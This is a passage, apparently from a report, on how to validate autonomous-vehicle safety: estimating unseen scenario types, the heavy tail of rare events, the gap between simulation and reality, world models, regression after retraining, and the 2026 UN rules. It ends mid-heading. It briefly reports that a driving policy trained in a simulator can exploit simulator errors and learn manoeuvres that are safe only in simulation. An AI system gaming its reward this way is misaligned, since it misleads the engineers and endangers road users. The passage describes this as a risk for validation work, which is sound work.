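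### Estimating what nobody has seen

Biologists have a similar problem with species. Someone who has caught 10,000 insects cannot name the species that escaped, but can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), a paper that applies it to software testing. If n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

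P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded parking runs into kinds, and 40 kinds occur exactly once. The chance that the next run is of a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

The kinds seen only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next run will be of a new kind. Exactly 40 of the 10,000 runs are the only one of their kind, so if a team removed a run at random, the chance that its kind would be missing from the other 9,999 is 0.4%. The team would have called that run new if it had recorded the other 9,999 first, so the removed run can stand in for the next one. Strictly, this estimates the chance of a new kind after 9,999 runs rather than 10,000, so it is very slightly too high on average.

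Simple counting would give every unseen kind of situation a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that counting divides all the probability among the kinds already observed and leaves out the "missing probability mass" of the unseen ones.

At a rate of 0.4%, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each park twice a day would meet a new kind of situation about eight times a day. If 20 kinds occurred exactly twice (f₂ = 20), a standard 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The same counts give a lower limit on the number of missing kinds, known as Chao's bound, of f₁²/(2f₂) = 40²/(2 × 20) = 40. The 0.4% is therefore probably spread over at least 40 kinds.

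A kind of situation that occurred once is on the list, but one example is hardly enough to test or train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to kinds with fewer examples than a required minimum. By Good and Turing's reasoning, kinds seen fewer than three times have a combined probability of about (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃)/n. If 15 kinds occurred exactly three times, this is (40 + 40 + 45)/10,000, or 1.25%, about three times the probability for unseen kinds alone.

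The method also works for automatically generated tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that if no test has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will, since a first error would itself be something new. This limit applies only to tests from the same generator. A generator that produces only upright pedestrians will eventually stop producing anything new, and the estimate will fall towards zero even though a real car may still meet a child sitting in a car park. Any claim about unlisted situations on the road therefore has to be based on observations of real driving.

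### The coupon collector

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask how much driving a team has to record before it can call its list of scenario types complete. They treat the question as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets of football stickers a child must buy to get the whole set:

1. Sort the recorded driving into types and calculate how often each occurs.
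2. Add one invented type with a small probability p, and scale the others down so that the total stays at 1.
3. Draw types at random until every type has come up at least once, and repeat this many times on a computer.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in, say, 99% of the repetitions.

A team that has recorded more than this number of scenarios without finding a new type can treat its list as complete for types that occur with probability p or higher. In one example with 45 types of motorway scenario, 99% certainty for p = 0.0001 requires 46,561 scenarios. The hypothetical team has recorded 50,000, so it can stop collecting them, but it would need 512,982 for p = 0.00001.

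The rule of three from the previous section gives nearly the same answer. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the team needs about 4.6/p scenarios, or 46,000. The rule also explains why a list with 15 types needs almost as much data as one with 45. The invented type is the rarest, so it takes the longest to appear.

The simulation requires far more scenarios when the list already contains very rare types. Hauer and colleagues' city example has fifteen types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Even for p = 0.001 and 95% certainty, it needs about 46,000 scenarios, compared with about 3,000 for the motorway. Most of that data is needed to see the known rare types again, not to detect unlisted ones. Still, the extra caution is reasonable, because a list with many rare types is probably missing others, as the Good-Turing estimate also implies.

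The weak point is the threshold, because it applies to each type separately, and the total probability of all unlisted types is more useful for a safety case. If there were 10,000 unlisted types, each with a probability of one in a million, each would be a hundred times below the threshold of p = 0.0001, but together they would make up 1% of driving. The Good-Turing estimate would reveal them, because about 475 would appear exactly once in 50,000 observations.

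Three of the study's four distributions are invented. The fourth comes from real city driving in America, which earlier researchers had sorted into six hand-defined types. Hauer and colleagues note that sorting the data this way rules out discovering a seventh type.

### Is there enough field data?

De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, divide the question of whether a team has collected enough driving data into three parts. The first two are whether the data includes every class of scenario and whether it shows the full variety within each class. They answer only the third, which is whether the data shows the full variety of each single activity, such as braking.

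Their data came from 60 hours of ordinary driving by 20 people, with about 2,800 braking events that did not end in a full stop. They described each event by its average deceleration, the speed lost and the final speed, and estimated the probability distribution of these three values. Their measure of completeness is the expected squared difference between the estimated distribution f̂ and the true one f, added up over all values:

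MISE(n) = E[ ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x; n))² dx ]

The true distribution is unknown, so the team approximates the error from the data. The error shrinks slowly as the number of braking events grows. To reach a target of 0.003, the team needs about 800 events if deceleration is independent of the two speeds, but about 28,000, ten times what it had, if all three values depend on one another. The recordings show a fairly low correlation between deceleration and the speeds, so independence is a convenient approximation, but assuming it reduces the number of events needed by a factor of 35.

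For rare cases, de Gelder and colleagues recommend a target of about 0.001. Extending their fitted curves to that target gives roughly 54,000 events if independence is assumed and 13 million if it is not. These figures are only a rough guide because they extrapolate so far, but at the rate in their recordings, 13 million events would take more than 30 years of continuous driving.

Even a low error would be weak evidence about emergencies. The formula squares the difference in probability density, so values with a density close to zero add almost nothing to the error, even if the data omits them. The recorded decelerations go up to about 3 metres per second squared, far below that of an emergency stop.

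De Gelder and colleagues recognise the missing classes, the subject of this section, as an unseen-species problem, but leave it for later work. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), whose coverage measures appeared earlier, again list completeness as future research.

### What the estimates take for granted

All these methods assume that somebody can tell when a situation is new. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier et al., 2025) replaces hand-made scenario types with learned ones. A neural network turns each motorway scenario into a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest entry in a catalogue. The researchers choose the size of the catalogue in advance. A finer catalogue needs more data before it counts as complete, so a team can reach completeness sooner by making the categories coarser.

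Every scenario also has a nearest entry, so a car driving the wrong way down the motorway would get the label of the most similar ordinary manoeuvre. Engineers could add a limit beyond which a scenario counts as "none of these", but that limit would largely determine how many new kinds of scenario they found.

The observations also have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 parking runs took place over 200 days, and a street festival on one of those days produced 30 unusual kinds of situation, each several times. Because each kind was seen more than once, the 30 do not raise the Good-Turing estimate, even though they all occurred on the same day. Counting the days on which each kind occurred, rather than the runs, avoids this. Adding the original 40 gives 70 kinds that occurred on only one day. The estimate is then 70/200 = 0.35 new kinds a day, or about one every three days, compared with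 one every five days when counting by runs.

The count also holds only while driving conditions stay the same. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. A company has to start a new count when it enters a new city, and every company has to when a new kind of vehicle becomes popular.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the result measures a share of driving, which may be very different from the share of harm. Suppose the listed kinds make up 99.6% of parking runs and cause one serious injury in 10 million, while the unlisted kinds make up 0.4% and cause one in 10,000. In a billion runs, the listed kinds would injure about 100 people and the unlisted kinds 400, so a list that covers 99.6% of driving would cover only 20% of the harm. Unlisted kinds are plausibly more dangerous, because nobody has trained or tested the car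 on them.

### The heavy tail

In his slides, Koopman considers what a billion miles of testing would achieve if a car met one unsafe surprise every million miles. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The last row of the table is calculated from the other rows.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
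| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after repairing everything seen | Very many | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is new, by Good-Turing | Almost zero | About 99% |

Both cars have about a thousand surprises during the test. The engineers can repair nearly everything if there are only a few kinds of surprise, but if there are many kinds, they repair about a thousand different faults and the car is barely safer. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare events heavy-tailed. In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that driving, failing and fixing might never produce an acceptably safe car.

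The question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the slides is appropriate because the example assumes a heavy tail and doesn't show that traffic has one. A company could check by applying the Good-Turing estimate to its own list of surprises. If most of them occurred only once, the company is in the heavy-tail case, shown in the right-hand column.

A repair can also fix faults other than the one that prompted it. A detector retrained to recognise a seated child may also get better at recognising people kneeling to change a tyre. If every repair removed nine other kinds of surprise as well, the second car would go about 1.1 million miles between surprises, which is still a small gain. Repairs would have to generalise far more widely, as developers hope they will in large learned models. Koopman doubts that developers can count on this, because retraining sometimes fails to correct even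 the fault it targets (*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, 2026).

Another reply is to learn from near misses. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) suggests that a company could report unusual situations aggressively and respond before a similar one causes a loss. This works for kinds of situations that recur often enough. At Waymo's current pace of about 200 million miles a year, a kind that occurs once in 100 billion miles would come up about once every 500 years, so a fix for that kind alone would be nearly worthless.

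The best reply is that the heavy tail limits how much repairs can improve a car, but does not determine how safe the car is to begin with. A car can be safe even if there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, as long as their combined rate is low enough. Waymo's record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers includes situations that nobody listed, so it is evidence about that combined rate, within the limits described in the previous section.

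In the essay, Koopman accepts that nobody needs to catch every rare case. Companies do need to catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, which Koopman thinks is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Fleet growth makes this more urgent. In a mailing-list post, *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) observes that very rare events become visible once a company has many more vehicles on the road. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles would probably never have happened to Google's early test cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles, but Waymo's fleet should now encounter it about twice a year.

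### Arguments from structure

Engineers can also try to build a list in a way that shows it is complete. For example, a person near the parking car is either in its path, about to enter its path, or neither. These three classes cover everyone by definition, so new data cannot add a fourth. Schuldes and colleagues want "a certain completeness" of this kind in the concept behind a scenario database, so that it can classify every possible input. They consider such an argument feasible for an individual use case.

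Logic can guarantee that the classes cover every situation, but not that the vehicle will handle all the situations in a class alike. The class "in the path" includes an adult standing up, a child sitting down and a man lying under his car. A test with the adult provides little evidence about the other two. Splitting the class by posture would help, but somebody has to think of posture first, and then show that the list of postures is complete. A safety case needs a complete list of classes in which one test can stand for the rest, which is harder to write than a complete list of broad classes.

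Hazard analysis works backwards from a harm, such as the car hitting a person. An engineer asks how sensing, planning or braking could contribute to it, then looks for conditions that would trigger each fault. The detector might miss a person who looks unlike those in its training images, so the engineer considers height, clothing and posture. An engineer could think of the seated child this way without having seen one in a car park. ISO 21448 gives less obvious examples, such as the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera.

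Learned components limit the method because their faults may not make sense to a person. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. An analyst who studied the camera and the braking system would have had little reason to suspect that yellow clothing was a problem. Studying what the training data left out would have been more useful.

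A language model can suggest hazards that experts overlooked. Even GPT-3.5, an old model, did this in the earlier experiment when it suggested that a drone might have to dodge birds. Koopman's examples of local knowledge include Halloween and students who run across a busy road just before lectures start, and a model with information about the city could propose many more. It is probably less good at finding faults like the one involving the yellow raincoat, because people seldom write about what causes a particular detector to fail.

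Another approach is to make the car depend less on a list of situations. Koopman's slides describe pairing a complicated learned driver with a simple "checker", which triggers a safe response whenever the car is about to leave a region that engineers have defined as safe. A checker that stopped the car for any solid object in its path would not need to classify the object as a child or a kangaroo. It would still need sensors that register the object, and it would sometimes stop for a plastic bag. It would also miss dangers that don't involve obstacles, such as passing a stopped school bus when the lane beside it is clear.

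### What could show that a list is complete

Nothing can prove that a list of situations is complete for an open road, but some tests could show that it is seriously incomplete, and passing them would be some evidence of coverage.

Two groups can write lists independently and compare them. Suppose engineers name 40 hazards, a language model names 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model found 60% of the engineers' hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is

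N ≈ (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 hazards, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the lists are independent. If the engineers and the model drew on the same crash reports, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. It is therefore safer to treat four as a minimum.

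A company can also freeze its list of situations and check new near misses against it. If the next 300 all fit an existing entry, then by the rule of three, the share of near misses from unlisted kinds is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Near misses are a better sample than ordinary driving for this purpose because they are closer to the harm. The company would need a strict rule for what counts as fitting, because a vague entry such as "pedestrian in path" would fit every near miss involving a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. A reasonable rule is that the tests for the entry must have included the condition that caused the near miss. The method still cannot detect a danger that causes no near misses before its first crash.

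### School buses and a power cut

Waymo recalled its driving software in late 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The situation was clearly a listed one. Tech Brew (2026) reports that such incidents do not count as edge cases, because the situation is relatively common. In Koopman's essay, by contrast, anything under-represented in the training data is an edge case for the car, however common it is on the road.

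The single entry "school bus" covers many different situations. The stop sign on the side of the bus may be extended or folded back, and a person beside it may hold a stop paddle up or let it hang. A list with one box for school buses would show full coverage after one successful test. The failure to stop for buses therefore looks like a case where the situation was listed but there was too little evidence about its variations. More examples may not have fixed it. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses.

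An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 adds another cause. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes it, drawing on an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. A school bus had stopped with its red lights on and its stop signs out, and three human drivers went past it. The robotaxi sent a remote assistant, a person who helps the car from a distance, the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The car then passed the bus too. Koopman describes the remote assistant as having triggered the incident.

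The car had detected a possible problem and sent the assistant the right question, so adding school buses to its list would have changed nothing. The tests needed to cover the car and the assistant together, including wrong answers from the assistant. Koopman's essay lists four requirements: the car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to resolve the situation, and the assistant must not make a mistake that the car cannot correct. Koopman also warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so cars may not request help when they most need it.

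Hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and held up traffic across the city, according to the newsletter article *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Lists of road situations ordinarily include dead traffic lights, and a single car that stops at one is a nuisance. The trouble came from so many cars stopping at the same time.

Koopman concludes in his essay that companies need enough remote assistants to handle a sudden surge of requests. In an invented example, 1,000 cars request help at once and 20 assistants each need a minute per car, so the last car waits 50 minutes. Testing any one of those cars on an ordinary day would have shown a wait of about a minute. Stopping is normally safe for a car that can't resolve a situation, but a stopped car can block a fire engine, and hundreds of them can block many routes at once.

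The statistical estimates above would not have revealed this problem, because they treat each observation as a separate draw, and a power cut puts the whole fleet into the same rare situation together. Searching a scenario space that describes one car and its surroundings would also have missed it, because such a space has no parameter for how many other cars are waiting for help. Engineers could add one by simulating the fleet and its remote assistants as a single system, and then simulate floods, earthquakes and mobile network failures in the same way.

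## Whether simulated and earlier results still hold

The third premise of the safety argument for a vehicle is that results from simulation and from earlier versions of the software hold for the current vehicle on the road. For example, simulating a whole fleet during a flood is informative only if the simulated cars and water behave like real ones.

### Where simulators go wrong

Simulation differs from real driving in three main ways. The sensor data may be too clean or too sparse, such as a camera image without reflections or a lidar scan with too few points. The simulated car may steer or brake differently from the real one, perhaps because the simulator leaves out a slope. Simulated road users may also react too politely, too aggressively or not at all. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, reports that a simulator good enough for testing planning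 may still be unsuitable for testing perception.

A simulation can hide a failure that the real car has, or produce one that the real car does not have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the problem and calls the first error "false confidence" and the second a "false alarm". It notes that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, whereas a small timing error can change the result of a test near a braking threshold. A simulator that looks realistic can therefore still give wrong results, and the direct check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and with the real car.

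*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports tests of two driving programs for a small model car on indoor tracks. One program steered from camera images, and the other located obstacles by lidar and planned a path around them. In the "mixed" tests, the real car drove while a program added virtual objects to its real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road.

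| Program and track | Real | Simulated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either program, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator matched reality perfectly on the easy track. On the hard track, it predicted failures that did not happen for one program and missed real failures for the other, so a comparison using only the easy track would have missed these errors. When the researchers gave the lidar program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs, so its failures had come from perception. The numbers are small, but the mixed tests matched reality in every row, which suggests that using real sensor data is worth the extra effort.

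### Simulated scenarios on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made the comparison with a full-size car running Baidu's Apollo software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulations.

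The team chose seven scenarios to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had parameter values close to those of unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe. The 23 track runs gave these results:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

In physical tests, 62.5% of the unsafe simulated results and 93.3% of the safe ones held. In one of the unsafe runs, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. The 62.5% rate is a very good yield for finding failures, because only one in fifty simulated scenarios was unsafe.

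The bottom row matters more for a safety case, but it is weak evidence. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. Even a small error rate is serious because almost all the scenarios were safe in simulation. If 2% of those were unsafe on the track, they would make up 1.96% of all scenarios, compared with only 1.25% for the failures that the simulation correctly predicted.

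Only one track run contradicted a safe simulation. In simulation the car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two "clearly safe" scenarios, but on the track it came within 1.94 metres. Two more track runs of the same scenario were safe. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated several track runs again with their actual timing, five times each. The simulated paths still differed more from the real path than from one another, and they conclude that the simulator was "not yet accurate enough" to give guarantees about the real car.

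### Why a search makes the errors worse

Suppose a car fails in 500 of 100,000 scenarios in reality. The simulator shows all 500 failures, but also shows failures in another 500 scenarios that are actually safe. An engineer who checked scenarios at random would find the simulator right 99.5% of the time, but about half the failures collected by a search would be false, or more if the false ones have higher risk scores.

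Missing a real failure in simulation is worse for a safety case than finding a false one. The search favours scenarios with high risk scores, and a missed failure gets a low score, so the search may never test that part of the space. Training a car in the simulator can also exploit such errors. Training rewards low risk scores, so the car may learn a manoeuvre that is safe in simulation only because the simulated tyres grip too well on a wet floor. The car would then pass every test of that manoeuvre in the same simulator.

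In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping programs in three simulators. They first drove each program ten times along 16 preset roads in every simulator, and no run failed. They then searched for roads on which the car would leave its lane. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in other simulators. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads that were risky in both. But two simulators can have the same fault, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review that agreement between simulators does not show that they match reality.

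A simple simulator can miss most of the failures that a detailed one finds. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The results agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all the agreement was on safe scenarios. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The simple simulator reproduced between 11% and 25% of the failures from the detailed one, depending on the driving system.

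The team then trained a classifier to predict in which scenarios the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only in those scenarios. This found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. But when the team rechecked a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the detailed one. The method is good for finding failures, but a pass in the simple simulator is poor evidence of safety.

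Some simulator faults are ordinary software bugs. The search tool *DriveFuzz* (2022) found 33 new bugs, some in the driving software and some in the simulators. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for collisions that a simulator's collision detector misses. In such cases, a car could hit an object and still pass the test.

### Simulators that learn from video

World models are a newer kind of simulator in which a neural network predicts what the car's sensors will record next, based on what they have recorded so far and what the car does. Waymo (2026) built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe different weather in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors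 would have recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how realistic its simulations are. Such figures would be hard to get for the simulated elephant, because checking its lidar data requires real lidar data from an elephant. If the car hits the simulated elephant, engineers have a useful lead to investigate, but if it stops in time, they have learned little about how it would respond to a real one.

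Realism is easier to measure in recorded traffic. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares the plans a driving program makes from real camera images with those it makes from simulated versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. This is reassuring about ordinary driving, but if dangerous moments make up less than 1% of the frames, the simulated images could lead to the wrong decision in all of them without lowering agreement below 99%.

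*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) measures the behaviour of other vehicles, in scenarios chosen because they are difficult. It compares the real and simulated distributions of time to collision, acceleration and relative speed for 1,715 vehicles. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the real distribution, Q the simulated one and M the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

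The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose one real driver in 1,000 brakes to a halt for no reason, simulated drivers never do, and the distributions otherwise match. The divergence is then about 0.0005, which looks like an almost perfect match even though the simulator cannot produce these sudden stops.

World models may also learn about rare events from different sources than they use for ordinary driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that ordinary recordings contain few collisions or emergency manoeuvres, so its developers added crashes from conventional simulators, including CARLA, and used a video generator to create hazards based on 10,000 real driving clips. They reviewed the generated videos by hand and removed inconsistent ones. Still, a model that learns many of its crashes from other simulators may be wrong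 about crashes even if it is accurate about the ordinary traffic it learned from real recordings.

Robotics research provides more direct evidence on how well world models reproduce failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply changed a robot's success rate in a conventional simulator. In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which a robot would fail. If driving models have the same weakness, the boundary of a risky region will look less steep than it is, and engineers may misplace it.

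### When the driver and the simulator share a model

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can use one learned model both to train a driving program and to audit the result. Xiaomi uses its model as a simulator for training and testing, and also as part of a system that plans the driving. In 2025, Waymo described its driver and simulator as derived from one foundation model. Genie 3 was trained on a much wider range of videos than Waymo's own, which may make the new simulator more independent of the driver, but the announcement does not specify how much the driver and simulator still share.

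As with Waymo's Critic, an AI driver and a simulator that share a model can share its mistakes, and more simulated runs will not reveal them. Finding them takes evidence from outside the shared model, such as track tests, recorded drives or an independently built simulator. Developers do not always publish such evidence. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a world model used for both training and evaluation. It reports that road testers noticed better driving after the training, but gives no road-test figures.

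### From one software version to the next

Even a perfect simulator gives results only for the software version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that tests support a reliability claim only for that same version. It says data from earlier versions are probably unusable for learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how those components work.

Retraining changes weights that a neural network uses for many different images, so extra training on night scenes can affect what it detects by day. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "regression faults" for cases that worked before retraining and fail afterwards. In their illustration, retraining raises a network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, which on 10,000 images would reduce the errors from 230 to 100. The accuracy would be the same whether retraining corrected 130 errors and caused none, or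 corrected all 230 and caused 100 new ones.

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes an experiment that used two search methods to find situations close to failure, then retrained driving models on them. Success on the training track stayed at 100% with both methods. On one unseen track, retraining on situations from one method lowered a model's success rate from 70% to 57%, while retraining on situations from the other raised it.

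### Fifty failures repaired, one created

Suppose a search finds 50 failures of the parking car, all involving pedestrians in dark clothes at night. The car meets this situation in 4 of every 100,000 real parking runs. The developers retrain the detector with more night images, and the car then passes all 50 tests. But the new detector misses people in pale clothes against a sunlit wall, whom the old one detected. The car meets this situation in 10 of every 100,000 runs. Retraining has therefore raised the real failure rate from 4 to 10 in 100,000, even though it fixed every known failure.

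Whether the engineers notice depends on what they test next. In this example, the new risky region takes up 1% of the scenario space, which has parameters for clothing and sunlight.

| Tests after the repair | Chance of finding the new failure |
|---|---|
| The same 50 tests | 0% |
| 1,000 variations of them, all at night | 0% |
| 300 new scenarios, spread at random over the space | 95% |
| 10,000 new scenarios, drawn as often as they occur in real parking | 63% |

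The 50 old tests are still worth running, because a failure would show that the repair had not worked. Passing them is weak evidence, since a detector that had memorised those scenes would pass too. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) helps with this problem by generating varied scenarios around the cause of a known failure, so engineers can check whether the repair removed the cause or only the symptom. This method supplements the original search but does not replace it.

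Engineers need a new search to find where a new version of the driving system fails, and a new random sample to estimate its failure rate. Repeating every test from the old search would not be enough, because a guided search concentrates its tests around the risky region of the version it was testing. Those tests may be sparse where the new version fails.

Developers can also hold some tests back. If they had trained on 25 of the 50 failures and held back the other 25, passing all of the held-back tests would show with 95% confidence that less than about 11% of the old region still fails. This assumes that the 25 are a random sample of the region. A held-back set from the whole ODD could also reveal new failures, but it becomes less useful each time the developers try another version on it. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one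 of 20 will pass.

Retesting every version takes time. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), two updates to a cruise control system and three to a lane-keeping system give 11 new combinations of software. The full set of 224 tests takes 59 hours, so running it for every combination would take 27 days on one simulator. The paper looks for an order of tests that reveals failures early. This saves time when a version is faulty, but if a version passes the first tests, the order provides no evidence about the tests the team skips.

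### What the safety case has to record

A description of the scenario space can survive a software update, because it describes the traffic and not the car. The test results, the risky region and the failure rate belong to one version of the car in one version of the simulator. A program can keep track of the versions, but a coverage claim also needs records of the following:

- the parts of the car for which the engineers have validated the simulator, and any base model or training data that it shares with the driving software
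- matched simulated and real runs, with the number of errors in each direction and the way the engineers chose the runs
- the scenarios that developers used for training or repair, which no longer count as independent tests
- the new search and new random sample for the released version, and the number of earlier versions that the developers tried on any held-back tests

In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for matched runs of this kind, with separate results for routine scenarios and for those close to the boundary between pass and fail. The reason for wanting many of them is a simple inequality:

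P(fails on the road) ≤ P(fails in simulation) + P(passes in simulation but fails on the road)

Suppose engineers draw 300,000 simulated runs from a good model of real parking and see no failures. The rule of three puts the first term on the right below 1 in 100,000. They then repeat 300 of the runs, chosen at random, with a real car on a track that reproduces real conditions, and again see no failures. This shows only that the second term is below 1 in 100, so the limit for the road is also about 1 in 100. Lowering it much would take more track runs, since even another million simulations would hardly change it. Fremont's team needed eight people and a full day for about 25 track runs, so even these 300 would take 12 days.

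## What regulators and companies accept as enough

Tests can put an upper limit on a car's failure rate, but someone has to decide whether that limit is low enough. Suppose the parking car completes 3,000 randomly chosen runs without a collision, and its maker wants to show a collision rate below 1 in 800. By the rule of three, the limit is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so the car passes. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 1 in 650, so the car fails on the same results. The data do not determine which confidence level to require or whether the target should be 1 in 800 or 1 in 80,000, so someone has to choose both and defend those choices to the people who bear the risk.

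A stricter standard can also cause harm. If the car is safer than the drivers it would replace, delaying it for another year of testing allows collisions that it would have avoided.

### The UN rules of 2026

Two new UN rules with the same technical content determine who decides whether a safety case is enough in much of the world. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted both on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 one. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that the 1958 agreement lets companies sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks, while the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have joined, has no such mutual recognition.

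Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The Regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, have objected. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. The Regulation should come into force at the end of January 2027.

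Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the main duties of a manufacturer:

- run a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the vehicle from development to daily use and undergoes regular internal and external audits
- write a safety case to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD
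- show that its simulations are credible, and test on tracks and real roads as well
- monitor the vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

The authority reviews the evidence and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. It does require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no finite number of tests could demonstrate. The practical standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the rules compare the vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), from a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a British proposal that each manufacturer should explain how it applies this comparison. One permitted approach is to define a reference driver.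 At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels about 10 metres further before braking than one who reacts in 0.75 seconds. Two companies that chose different reaction times could therefore disagree about whether the same collision was avoidable.

Under mutual recognition, many countries rely on one authority's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also apply to authorities that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Companies therefore have a reason to apply to an authority that is easy to satisfy.

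### What the Regulation requires on coverage

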